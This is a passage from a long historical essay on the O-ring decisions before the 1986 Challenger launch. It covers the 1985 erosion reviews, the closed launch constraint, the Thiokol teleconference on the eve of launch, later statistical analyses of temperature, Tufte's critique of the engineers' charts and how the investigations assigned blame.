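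The test measured only how well the rubber followed the metal by itself. In a motor, gas pressure was also supposed to push the ring into the gap. The results mattered most for the secondary ring, which had to stay in contact with the metal while the joint opened to back up the primary. The joint opened within about six tenths of a second, so the ring in the test was too slow even at 75°F.

Thiokol wrote up the results on June 3, 1985. Brian Russell, one of its engineers, sent them to Marshall on August 9 in answer to questions about the secondary O-ring, which served as the backup seal. If the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds, he wrote, there was a "very high probability" that the secondary would hold. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds the probability was lower, and from 330 to 600 it was small. Arthur Walker, a member of the commission, later asked Mulloy whether "high probability"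 meant 70 percent or 90 percent. Mulloy did not know, but he agreed that he had relied on it.

In a presentation to Marshall on September 10, Thiokol discussed the resilience of the secondary ring without mentioning temperature. The commission found that Jesse Moore at Level I, Arnold Aldrich at Level II and the director of Kennedy Space Center did not know of Thiokol's concern about cold after 51-C.

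### The ring that never sealed

Flight 51-B launched on April 29, 1985, but Thiokol did not take apart the flight's left nozzle joint until June 25, after 51-G had already flown. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch, well over half its thickness, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held, with 0.032 inch burned away.

Mulloy called the burned secondary ring "a new and significant event". Thiokol and Marshall traced it to the leak check. Technicians had tested this joint at only 100 psi, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was faulty from the start. Technicians would now test nozzle joints at 200 psi. Thiokol also calculated that if gas did get past a primary ring, the secondary would lose at most 0.075 inch, and rings in hot-gas tests had sealed after losing 0.125 inch.

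This explanation fitted the evidence and gave NASA a specific change to make before the next launch. It also allowed managers to treat the failure as a fault in one assembly. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, thought the failure should also have made them doubt their figure for the field joints. They had relied on similar calculations of maximum erosion for both kinds of joint, and a nozzle ring had just lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy answered that the calculation was correct for a ring that sealed, and that crews were already testing the field joints at 200 psi. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, pointed out that the model's constants came from a line drawn through the middle of scattered test data, some of it off by a factor of two in either direction. Mulloy said he had not known this.

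He presented the erosion to Level I on July 2. In his charts, he listed it as "closed" because of the higher leak-check pressure and, for the first time in a readiness review, gave reasons for accepting erosion of a secondary ring. The commission noted that the charts omitted how badly the prediction had failed. Thiokol had by then revised its predicted maximum from 0.090 to 0.070 inch, but the actual loss was 0.171 inch.

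Marshall's tracking system recorded a launch constraint for the nozzle joint on July 10, eight days after that review. The separate record for erosion in the field joints listed the constraint as "none". When Ride asked Mulloy why he had not put one on the field joint as well, he said he had not really thought about it. He suggested that the primary rings in those joints had always sealed up to then.

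Mulloy could lift the constraint himself, and he did so for six flights in a row based on data Wear brought him. Ride asked whether he had ever told the higher reviews that he was waiving a constraint. Mulloy answered that he had discussed the erosion, but not in those words. The constraint's absence from the July 2 review proves little because it was not formally entered until later, but its absence from every later briefing the commission checked is harder to excuse.

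Mulloy had been willing to delay a launch before. After severe erosion of a nozzle's lining on STS-8, he rejected the argument that the next shuttle could fly with the nozzles it had. Crews rolled the shuttle back from the pad and replaced a segment, which delayed the launch by about two months. In 1985, by contrast, he believed he had an adequate explanation and a remedy.

Word of the constraint did not reach the Titan rocket program either. Donald Kutyna, an Air force general on the commission, had been responsible for the Titan rockets, whose joint was the basis for the shuttle's. He had heard nothing about the O-rings in that post. On the morning of the hearing he called the Titan office, whose staff had received no warning of a major problem. Mulloy said he had contacted someone at the company that made the Titan motor, and that engineers at lower levels had exchanged information.

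### The briefing Headquarters did get

Headquarters had its own source on 51-B, a propulsion engineer who was in Utah when Thiokol opened the joint. Three days later, Michael Weeks, the deputy who had signed the waiver in 1983, received a memo reporting that the primary ring had burned through. It included a reminder that Thiokol had not yet answered the 1984 order to review the seals. Level I then asked for a full briefing.

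On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall presented more than fifty charts listing every known case of erosion in the field, nozzle and igniter joints. They concluded that if the primary ring in a field joint leaked, the secondary might not seal the motor, and they called the lack of a good secondary seal there "most critical". They recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible.

They also recommended continuing to fly while work to eliminate the erosion went on "at an accelerated pace". According to the same list, existing data showed that flying was safe as long as crews tested every joint at 200 psi, kept the sealing surfaces clean and met the requirements for squeezing the rings. None of the listed conclusions or recommendations linked the danger to cold.

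The Rogers Commission judged that the O-ring history presented to Headquarters was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, which took off eight days after the briefing. That finding puts part of the responsibility on Headquarters and shows that Marshall did not hide the O-ring problem from everyone above it. But the people who knew the joint best had recommended continuing to fly when they gave Headquarters the facts about erosion. The briefing also took place outside the readiness reviews, so no one had to sign off on a launch based on it. Afterwards, Mulloy asked to close the 1984 order.

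Even so, knowledge of the problem remained uneven. James Beggs, NASA's administrator at the time, told the commission he had had no specific concerns about the joint. John Young, who headed the Astronaut Office, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

### Memos inside Thiokol

Some of the strongest warnings of 1985 stayed within the contractor, Thiokol. On July 22, Boisjoly wrote that without a timely solution, Thiokol might lose the motor contract to a competitor or NASA might lose a flight. Nine days later he wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. He argued that everyone had assumed it was safe to fly while engineers worked on a solution, and that flight 51-B had changed that view. If a field joint failed in the same way, it would be "a jump ball" whether the secondary ring held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated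 team with the field joint as its first priority.

Lund announced a task force on August 20. Two days later Arnold Thompson, the supervisor of structures, urged quick measures such as thicker shims and a fatter O-ring while the longer redesign went on. The fatter ring would not fit the joints that Thiokol assembled at its factory, because the rubber would overfill the groove when workers heated the joints. Some people also feared that quality inspectors would confuse two rings of nearly the same size.

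On October 1, Robert Ebeling, who managed the department for the motor's igniter and final assembly, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to it, and that they were producing more paperwork than data. He ended, "This is a red flag." Three days later, Boisjoly complained that management was not supporting the team.

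Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster program, told the commission that some of the team had wanted to bypass the company's procedures for moving and handling flight hardware, and that he had refused because doing so might damage the hardware. He said he had met with them in October and encouraged them to raise obstacles through their own management chains, and he thought the work improved afterwards. His case for the rules was reasonable, but following them slowed a safety repair to the pace of ordinary work while the shuttle kept flying.

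Marshall knew about the slow progress. James Kingsbury, its director of science and engineering, had told Mulloy on September 5 that the work did "not appear to carry the priority which I attach to this situation". But Mulloy testified that nobody had proposed to him that NASA stop flying, and that he learned of internal memos proposing this only after the accident. By December, Ebeling was telling other task force members that Thiokol should not ship another motor until it had fixed the joint. He replied "Unfortunately, not to the right people" when asked whether he had voiced this concern.

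### Within experience base

In the autumn reviews, a standard phrase largely replaced the description of damage. On September 9, Wear described the erosion from 51-I to the booster board. The three higher-level reviews received a single line about the same damage, which called it nozzle erosion "within experience base". The O-ring had eroded by 0.064 inch, more than any field joint O-ring ever had.

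Level I heard on November 18 that the nozzle erosion on 61-A lay "within previously accepted experience". The right nozzle ring had lost 0.075 inch, more than Thiokol's revised maximum and more than in any earlier nozzle erosion except on 51-B. It counted as within experience mainly because the failed ring on 51-B had extended the range to 0.171 inch. The statement did not cover the blow-by in two field joints, the first anomaly in a field joint since 51-C, although the rings there were undamaged. The commission's main report says that nobody mentioned the flight's anomalies at Level I, which is hard to reconcile with the November 18 statement quoted in its own appendix.

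William Rogers, the commission's chairman, attacked the "slickness of the words" when Wear used the similar phrase "within our data base". Feynman objected that damage varied a great deal from joint to joint, even on one flight, so the next case could be a little worse than the worst so far. Mulloy answered that Thiokol had run tests to find the physical limit of erosion and had not relied on past luck alone. This was a reasonable argument for rings that sealed, but the primary ring on 51-B had not sealed.

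The appendix shows that after 61-B, higher review levels were told less about the O-rings, although the damage had not changed. On December 2, the booster board heard a partial description of the damage, which covered erosion in both nozzle joints and blow-by in one of them. Two days later, Mulloy told the Projects Board that O-ring performance was "within experience base". On December 11, Level I was told "No 61-B flight anomalies". The Center Board was briefed between those last two reviews, but the commission's copy of that briefing was incomplete, so it is unclear at which stage "within experience base" became "No 61-B flight anomalies".

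The booster and projects boards held their reviews for Challenger's final flight, 51-L, on January 3 and 8, 1986, before the previous flight, 61-C, launched on January 12. The Center Board met on January 13, before 61-C's boosters were available for inspection. On January 15, Mulloy nonetheless reported "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" and "No Major Problems or Issues" at Level I.

Mulloy testified that he received the inspection results only after that review, once crews had separated the joints. He said he then reported the damage at the review held a day before launch. The erosion was slight, 0.004 inch in a field joint and 0.011 inch in a nozzle joint. There is no sign that he knew about it on January 15, but he also had no basis for reporting that there was none. Three months earlier, the booster board's charts for 51-J had used "TBD" (to be determined), apparently because nobody had yet inspected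 the motors, and that entry would have been accurate on January 15 too.

### Closing the record

Marshall's tracking system was supposed to catch problems that the presentations left out. At Wear's and Mulloy's reviews, a quality office representative announced which problems were still open and checked that the presenters dealt with them. The representative did not announce the O-ring problem for 51-L because the system listed it as closed.

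The closure began with a telephone conference in December 1985. Marshall wanted Thiokol to clear old problems from the list, especially those more than six months old. Russell understood that the request came from Kingsbury, who had asked for more urgency in September. On December 6, Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the erosion problems. Four days later Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor, forwarded the request to Wear and noted that a full solution was still some time away.

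Russell told the Rogers Commission that engineers normally closed a problem once they had made a correction and verified it. When Rogers asked why he had proposed closing this one while they were still looking for a correction, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

He and his colleagues also had a better answer, which was that the task force and the readiness reviews were both following the erosion. Ebeling counted three places where engineers had to report it. Boisjoly, who had written the most alarming memos of the summer, called the change a "simple matter of bookkeeping". Another commissioner, Joseph Sutter, replied that an open entry would have kept pressure on management. The engineers were right that nobody working on the seals would forget them, but their argument depended on the readiness reviews continuing to give a full account of the problem. By December those reviews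 were reducing it to "within experience base".

Wear and Mulloy both testified that they had rejected the closure. But Wear had never answered McDonald's letter, and believed that the problem stayed open without an answer. The staff who ran the tracking system took the letter as sufficient. They recorded the contractor's closure on December 18 and added on January 23, five days before the launch, that the problem was "considered closed". The alert was due at Wear's and Mulloy's reviews, which were over by January 23, so the December entry explains why it was missing. On December 24, Wear wrote to Thiokol that it had 20 open problems and had closed only one in six months. He said he had meant that Thiokol should solve them faster.

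Mulloy called the entries an error by the people who kept the system. Rogers thought the whole system had failed if one letter could remove a constraint that had worried engineers for years. An alert in January might have changed little, since it would have gone to Wear and Mulloy, who already knew about the problem and believed the constraint was still in force. Mulloy confirmed that he had, in effect, waived the constraint for 51-L as well, but this time nobody recorded a waiver.

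## The night before the Challenger launch

By late January 1986, Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, and the reviews for Challenger had passed without mentioning it. Cold weather made it a concern again. At 12:36 p.m. Eastern time on January 27, the Mission Management Team called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. When the team met again at 2:00 p.m., with Moore, Aldrich, Mulloy and Lucas present, forecasters expected about eleven hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. The team discussed how freezing would affect the launch pad's drains, showers and fire suppression system, but nobody raised the O-rings. The managers decided to go on with fueling and asked everyone to call if a problem came up.

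According to the Rogers Commission's chronology, Marshall's motor manager, Lawrence Wear, asked Thiokol's Boyd Brinton at about 1:00 p.m. whether the company had any concerns about the cold, given what it had said after flight 51-C. Brinton telephoned Utah, and at 2:30 Robert Ebeling convened an hour-long meeting with Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. Ebeling recalled that they were adamant about the cold because the forecast was "way below our data base" and below the temperatures they had qualified the motor for.

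At about 4:00 Ebeling reached Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald got the latest forecast, a low of 22°F before dawn and about 26°F at launch, and passed it on to Utah. He wanted Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, involved, and he wanted the launch temperature to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". He could not reach Mulloy, so he called Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, who arranged a conference call.

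### Delay, or questions

On the first call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers explained the danger to the seals and said they thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of the Shuttle Projects Office, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was also on the call but thought Thiokol was raising questions "which required looking into". Lovingood suggested including Lucas and James Kingsbury in a second call that evening and then taking the matter to Levels II and I. At about 6:30 he telephoned Reinartz at his motel and told him that if Thiokol persisted, NASA should not launch and Reinartz should alert Aldrich.

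Reinartz did not alert Aldrich. At about 7:00 he and Mulloy told Lucas and Kingsbury about Thiokol's concerns and the plan for a second call. Reinartz did not recall mentioning Lovingood's suggestion that Lucas and Kingsbury take part. When a commissioner asked whether he was the one who had decided not to take the matter to Level II, he said yes. Before the engineers had presented any charts, their advice to delay had become a set of questions, and the program manager would not be told about those either. Reinartz reasonably wanted to see the data first, but Lovingood had only asked him to warn Aldrich that a recommendation might be coming.

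### Fifty-three degrees

The second call began at 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts to Marshall and Kennedy. The commission listed 34 participants, all from Thiokol or Marshall. Boisjoly began with a chart from the August briefing at Headquarters, which he had not changed because he thought it still applied.

He expected the cold to make the primary ring seal more slowly by hardening the rubber, thickening the grease and reducing the squeeze on the ring. If it did not seal within the first 170 milliseconds, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over.

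When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify this, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that flight 61-A had also had soot behind a ring, after a launch with the O-rings at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware, replied that the blow-by on 51-C, at 53°F, had been much worse. Asked again for data, he said he had only what was on the charts. He and Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more measurements of how well the rings sprang back.

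Lund then gave the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the advice of his engineers.

Mulloy disagreed with their reasoning. He argued that NASA had accepted in 1982 that it was flying with only one dependable ring, and that nothing in the charts changed the case for flying that way. George Hardy, now Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled", but he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection. He later explained that he was appalled by the interpretation of some of the data. Lund thought Hardy was appalled by the recommendation itself, and testified that the remark made him wonder what he had missed.

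Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a limit on joint temperature, and a limit of 53°F might keep it on the ground until April. He had a point about the number, because 53°F was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, not a measured point at which the seals stopped working. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report that the O-rings had held in four ground firings at calculated temperatures of 47 to 50°F. But the air temperature forecast for the launch was about 20 degrees lower than the temperatures in those firings.

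### The management hat

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but the discussion in Utah lasted half an hour. Thiokol muted its line at about 10:30. Just before that, McDonald, speaking from Kennedy, urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Mulloy noted that this was McDonald's first comment of the call, and Hardy took it as support for launching.

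While the line was muted and the managers in Utah could not hear, McDonald said he did not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy answered that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was "asinine", because that much propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold.

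Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah, opened the caucus by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers, put a pad of paper in front of them and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried once more with photographs of the soot from 51-C and 61-A. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space division, made the decision without asking the engineers to vote. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching, though he accepted that managers had the right to overrule him. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion that had to end in a judgment call.

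The managers agreed on two reasons to launch. The first was that a primary ring could survive three times as much erosion as in the previous worst case. They relied on earlier tests in which rings had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. That was about three times the loss on 51-C but only 2.4 times the loss on STS-2. The margin did not cover a ring that sealed too late, which Boisjoly feared. Mulloy told the commission that the tests with damaged rings were run at ambient temperature. Thiokol also had two cold-gas tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but they used a scaled test device rather than a real joint.

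The managers also reasoned that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, but NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982.

At about 11:00 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he read from a handwritten note recommending launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone had comments or disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it at 11:45.

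Marshall's managers had not heard the caucus, so they did not know that Thompson and Boisjoly had kept objecting. Kilminster did not tell them, and neither did Boisjoly, who felt he had done all he could. But the managers had just spent nearly two hours listening to those engineers argue for a delay, and Thiokol had then changed its recommendation within half an hour, without new measurements. The managers could have asked Lund or Boisjoly directly whether the engineers had changed their minds.

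### What went up the line overnight

After the call, McDonald again argued for a delay at Kennedy. If the O-rings were not reason enough, he said, there was also ice on the pad and bad weather in the booster recovery area. He was told that these issues were not his concern but would be passed on as advice. At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy reported that the recovery ships might be 40 miles away when the boosters hit the water, and that NASA could lose the parachutes. They discussed the ice briefly and did not mention the O-rings.

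NASA had an advisory launch criterion for weather in the recovery area, which required Mulloy to discuss the conditions. It had no criterion for joint temperature, so Aldrich heard about the threat to the parachutes but not about the threat the joints posed to the crew.

Mulloy defended not telling Aldrich about the seals by calling them a Level III issue that had been resolved. He said his project worked through many problems that never went to Aldrich, and this one had needed no waiver. Some rule like this is necessary, or the program manager would hear about everything. But Aldrich testified that the program required projects to bring critical problems to Level II and through it to Level I. Calling the issue resolved also ignored the fact that Thiokol had advised against the launch and then reversed itself over its engineers' objections, which Aldrich had no way of knowing.

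At the hearings, Kutyna asked Mulloy why he had not escalated the decision. Mulloy answered that he had, because Reinartz had been on the call and Mulloy had told Lucas at about 5:00 a.m. Kutyna pointed out that Lucas was not in the launch decision chain. Reinartz was in the chain, but he had already decided not to involve Level II.

Lucas testified that he had asked that morning how the matter had been "dispositioned". Reinartz told him that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather, that both organizations had discussed it thoroughly, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Lucas understood that everyone agreed. Under further questioning, he said he had also learned that some at Thiokol had initially recommended not launching below 53°F, but Kilminster's signed fax had reassured him. By his account, he did not know that the engineers still objected. He passed nothing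 on to Aldrich or Moore.

Between 7:00 and 9:00 a.m., the crew checking the pad for ice used an infrared instrument and measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The crew did not report the readings because there was no launch criterion for surface temperature. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

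### Proving that it would fail

In a readiness review, a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was safe to fly. Boisjoly said the second call was the "total reverse", because the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund said Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, but that evening he and his colleagues looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work and could not find one. He told the commission that he should have noticed that "the roles kind of switched", but realized it only days later.

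The reversal mattered because there was so little evidence. No shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F, so nobody could prove that the joint would work in the high twenties or that it would fail. The lack of data would have stopped the launch if the engineers had been asked to show that it was safe, but they were asked to show that the joint would fail, so the launch went ahead. Even a correct warning could not have met this standard. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints on Challenger had not failed, so if Boisjoly had proved that all of them would, he would have been wrong.

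Not everyone on the call thought the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who said it had been "very much like a Flight Readiness Review", and Hardy, who could not imagine anyone knowingly accepting more risk to save a few hours. Hardy seems sincere, but he assumed that the decision-makers recognized the extra risk. Robison and colleagues argue that the decision-makers could consider the shuttle ready only by presuming it would succeed unless someone showed it would fail.

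The same thing happened on the morning of the launch with another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell was worried that ice on the pad would come loose at ignition and hit the heat-shielding tiles. Rocco Petrone, who headed its shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company felt "it is not safe to launch". At the 9:00 a.m. meeting, his vice president Robert Glaysher said Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich remembered this as a refusal to give "an unqualified go" because of a small risk that nobody could quantify. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch.

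Ice did not cause the accident, and the Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. But the commission also concluded that NASA seemed to be asking Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe. John Peller, Rockwell's chief engineer on the ice problem, had never said "no-go". NASA normally asked him to prove that a launch was safe, and he had told NASA that he could not.

### The flights without damage

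The managers on the second call also saw only part of the temperature evidence. According to the Rogers Commission, they compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage but left out the flights without it. Damage had occurred at both ends of the range from 53 to 75°F, so the comparison showed no pattern.

Those flights change the picture. Damage to field joints had occurred on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Four cool flights and three warm ones look like an even mixture until one knows that there had been only four cool flights in all. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven with damage would have been

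(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about one in 300. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. The commission itself went further and called damage almost certain below 65°F, which is a lot to conclude from four flights. If the true chance had been 50 percent, all four would still have shown damage one time in sixteen.

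A tally of joint damage that left out temperatures could look harmless. A chart from the commission's hearings, published by NASA, showed some erosion of the primary O-ring in six of 171 field joints and soot behind the ring in two. The 24 flights had only 144 field joints in total, so the count apparently included ground firings too.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed 23 flights before Challenger using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. They found strong evidence that temperature affected damage. They also estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature usually given for the launch. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. The University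 of Waterloo uses the paper to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

Simonoff (1999) shows how the first step works. Each flight had six field joints with one primary ring in each, which makes 138 rings on 23 flights, and nine of them had been damaged. If *p* is the probability of damage to one ring and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, his fitted equation is

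ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 5.085 − 0.1156 *t*.

These values follow from the equation:

| O-ring temperature | Probability of damage to one ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3 percent | 0.2 |
| 65°F | 8 percent | 0.5 |
| 53°F | 26 percent | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82 percent | 4.9 |

The bottom row is the least certain, because it lies 22 degrees below the coldest flight. In Simonoff's 95 percent confidence interval, the odds of damage fall by between 2 and 19 percent for each degree of warming. Cooling from 53 to 31°F could therefore have multiplied the odds by anywhere from less than two to about a hundred. The estimate also depends on how an analyst records the damage. In the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a second version of the data raises the probability at 31°F from 82 to 99 percent.

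*Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates a 98.8 percent chance (range 89 to 100 percent) that at least one primary ring would fail on the flight, if the analysis starts with no particular expectation about temperature. Starting from engineers' beliefs about cold rubber lowers the estimate to 87.3 percent (range 62 to 99 percent). All 23 earlier flights in the data had come home, so "failure" here includes damage that a crew could survive. That is why these estimates can be so much higher than the 13 percent for a catastrophe.

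All of these analyses were done after the accident, and they support the commission's finding that neither NASA nor Thiokol had examined the flight history carefully enough to see the link. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) connects the accident with NASA's resistance to calculating risks as probabilities, and quotes a former head of reliability at the agency as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". A National Academies committee later used the O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis when it advised NASA on how to rank its critical parts.

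### The charge against the engineers

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for the decision to launch. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they had the right theory about cold but failed to show the evidence for it. He noted that none of Thiokol's 13 charts compared temperature with damage, and they left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier flights. He drew the graph he thought the engineers should have used, plotting a score for O-ring damage against temperature. Flight 51-C scored 11, far more than any other flight, while 61-A scored only 4. With that graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared" to launch. The claim spread widely. Tog says in *From Tog on Software Design* that the slide would have saved the crew.

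Some statistics teachers say the engineers did show a graph but left the undamaged flights off it. The online course chapter *Case study* attributes such a graph to the booster engineers at the teleconference. *Examples and applications* reproduces the same plot beside a complete one. This account is hard to reconcile with the engineers' charts. Tufte cites another researcher, who counted temperature on some charts and damage on others but found none relating the two. The comparison of only damaged flights seems to have come up in the discussion, when someone set the soot on 61-A against the soot on 51-C.

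Boisjoly answered Tufte in the 2002 paper, which he wrote with the philosopher Wade Robison and two former engineering students. He was defending his own conduct, but he also knew what data the engineers had had. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985 he had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches but had not received them. Even with those, the engineers would have needed to know how long each shuttle had stood in what weather, because the rings could be colder than the air. On 51-C the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F. Robison and colleagues say that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures and ring temperatures on one axis.

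They also say that he plotted the wrong variable on the other axis. His score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers feared blow-by, because gas passing a ring meant that it had not sealed. The two flights differed sharply in blow-by. The grease on 51-C had turned black along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while on 61-A it was light gray along 30 to 40 degrees.

This part of the reply explains persuasively what worried the engineers, but also shows how weak their case must have sounded. They had two flights with blow-by and one theory. Boisjoly took the soot at 75°F to mean that the seal was unreliable even in warm weather and would be worse in the cold, but to someone hearing the argument for a 53°F limit, it looked like evidence that temperature did not matter.

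Robison and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the engineers wanted no launches until they had found and fixed the problem. NASA had already decided in August to keep flying, so the engineers argued only against going outside the range of past flights. The documents from 1985 only partly support this. Ebeling had wanted to stop shipping motors, but Thiokol's August briefing had recommended continuing to fly. The paper also contains errors in the flight history, such as assigning the ring that lost 0.171 inch to 61-A, although the Rogers Commission traced it to 51-B.

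Tufte was right that the flights without damage were essential and that the engineers did not present them. The reply concedes that the engineers' presentation could have been better. But Tufte blamed them for withholding a pattern they had not been able to calculate, and NASA had not looked for it either. His graph might also have been less persuasive than he thought. Its coldest point would still have been 53°F, and Mulloy could have answered that nobody had shown what happened below that temperature.

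## How Challenger was explained, 1986–1996

The dispute over Tufte's graph is about whether better evidence would have stopped the launch. In 1986 the Rogers Commission concluded that it probably would have. A congressional committee disagreed within five months, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later rejected much of what both bodies had assumed about the managers.

### What the decision-makers did not know

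*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's June 1986 report, begins by saying that the people who approved the launch did not know about the recent history of the O-rings, Thiokol's first recommendation against launching, or its engineers' continued objections after their managers changed position. They also did not clearly understand Rockwell's concern about the ice. The commission wrote that if they had known all the facts, it was "highly unlikely" that they would have launched that day.

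Several witnesses supported this. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the seals. Both men said this after the accident, when it was easy to believe. But what managers did before the launch also suggests it was true. George Hardy refused to recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection, and Judson Lovingood told his superior that NASA should not fly if Thiokol persisted. Managers took a contractor's refusal seriously, but neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the program at Level II, nor Jesse Moore, who ran it at Level I, learned that Thiokol had refused.

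The commission blamed this partly on Marshall, whose managers tended to keep serious problems within the center and try to solve them there. It also found that NASA's system did not require every level of management to consider launch constraints or waivers of them. Aldrich said that Headquarters, too, had bypassed his office when it reviewed the seals with Marshall in the summer of 1985.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, maintained that his superiors had known about the O-ring problem. When William Rogers asked whom he had told, he answered, "Everyone, sir." The commission found this disturbing because the readiness papers for Challenger did not mention the problem. Mulloy was wrong about those papers, but he had a point about the earlier ones. Level I had accepted O-ring erosion in March 1984 and had heard about the burned secondary ring on 51-B in July 1985.

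### Poor judgment over several years

That earlier knowledge was central to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, published on October 29, 1986. The committee had heard 60 witnesses and searched the commission's database. It agreed that the joint had failed and that Marshall should have passed on the concerns about temperature. But it considered the underlying problem to be "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractors, not "poor communication or inadequate procedures".

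According to the committee, all levels of shuttle management had received information about the flawed joint. Nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month program of corrections. The committee concluded that engineers had recognized the problem early enough to redesign and replace the joints before January 1986. *Casing Joint Design*, another chapter of its report, argued that the joint was no longer working as designed once hot gas got through the putty, and that NASA and Thiokol had therefore accepted a percentage of failure when they accepted a degree of erosion in March 1984.

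The case is strong, but "all levels" overstates it. Aldrich had not taken part in the 1985 reviews, and the concern about cold had never reached Level I. The claim that nobody suggested grounding the shuttle is true only of official channels, since Robert Ebeling at Thiokol had told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors.

The committee also thought NASA was already circulating too much information, often without distinguishing the important from the trivial, so recipients had trouble "separating the wheat from the chaff". This gave it another reason to doubt that more reporting would have helped. A manager can miss a warning in a full set of reports as easily as one left out of a short summary.

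To explain the poor judgment, the committee pointed to the goal of 24 flights a year, which had put pressure on the whole agency. It admitted that Congress and the White House had helped create this pressure. NASA's contracts mostly rewarded contractors for meeting cost and schedule requirements. The safety staff had lost control of the problem tracking systems, had not challenged the engineering analysis of the seals, and had not given senior managers an independent view at the readiness reviews. That last failure was partly one of communication, because an independent view would have given the managers more information. The Rogers Commission and the committee differed mainly in how much weight they gave each failure.

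### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

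His figures for individual parts of the shuttle show a less tidy split:

| Basis of the estimate | What it covers | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, with 121 failures | One solid rocket | About 1 in 25 |
| Feynman's allowance for mature designs | One solid rocket | 1 in 50, or slightly below 1 in 100 with special care |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | The main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
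| Marshall's engineers | The main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | The main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | The main engines | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were about a hundred times more optimistic than the independent consultant, so being an engineer did not guarantee a realistic estimate.

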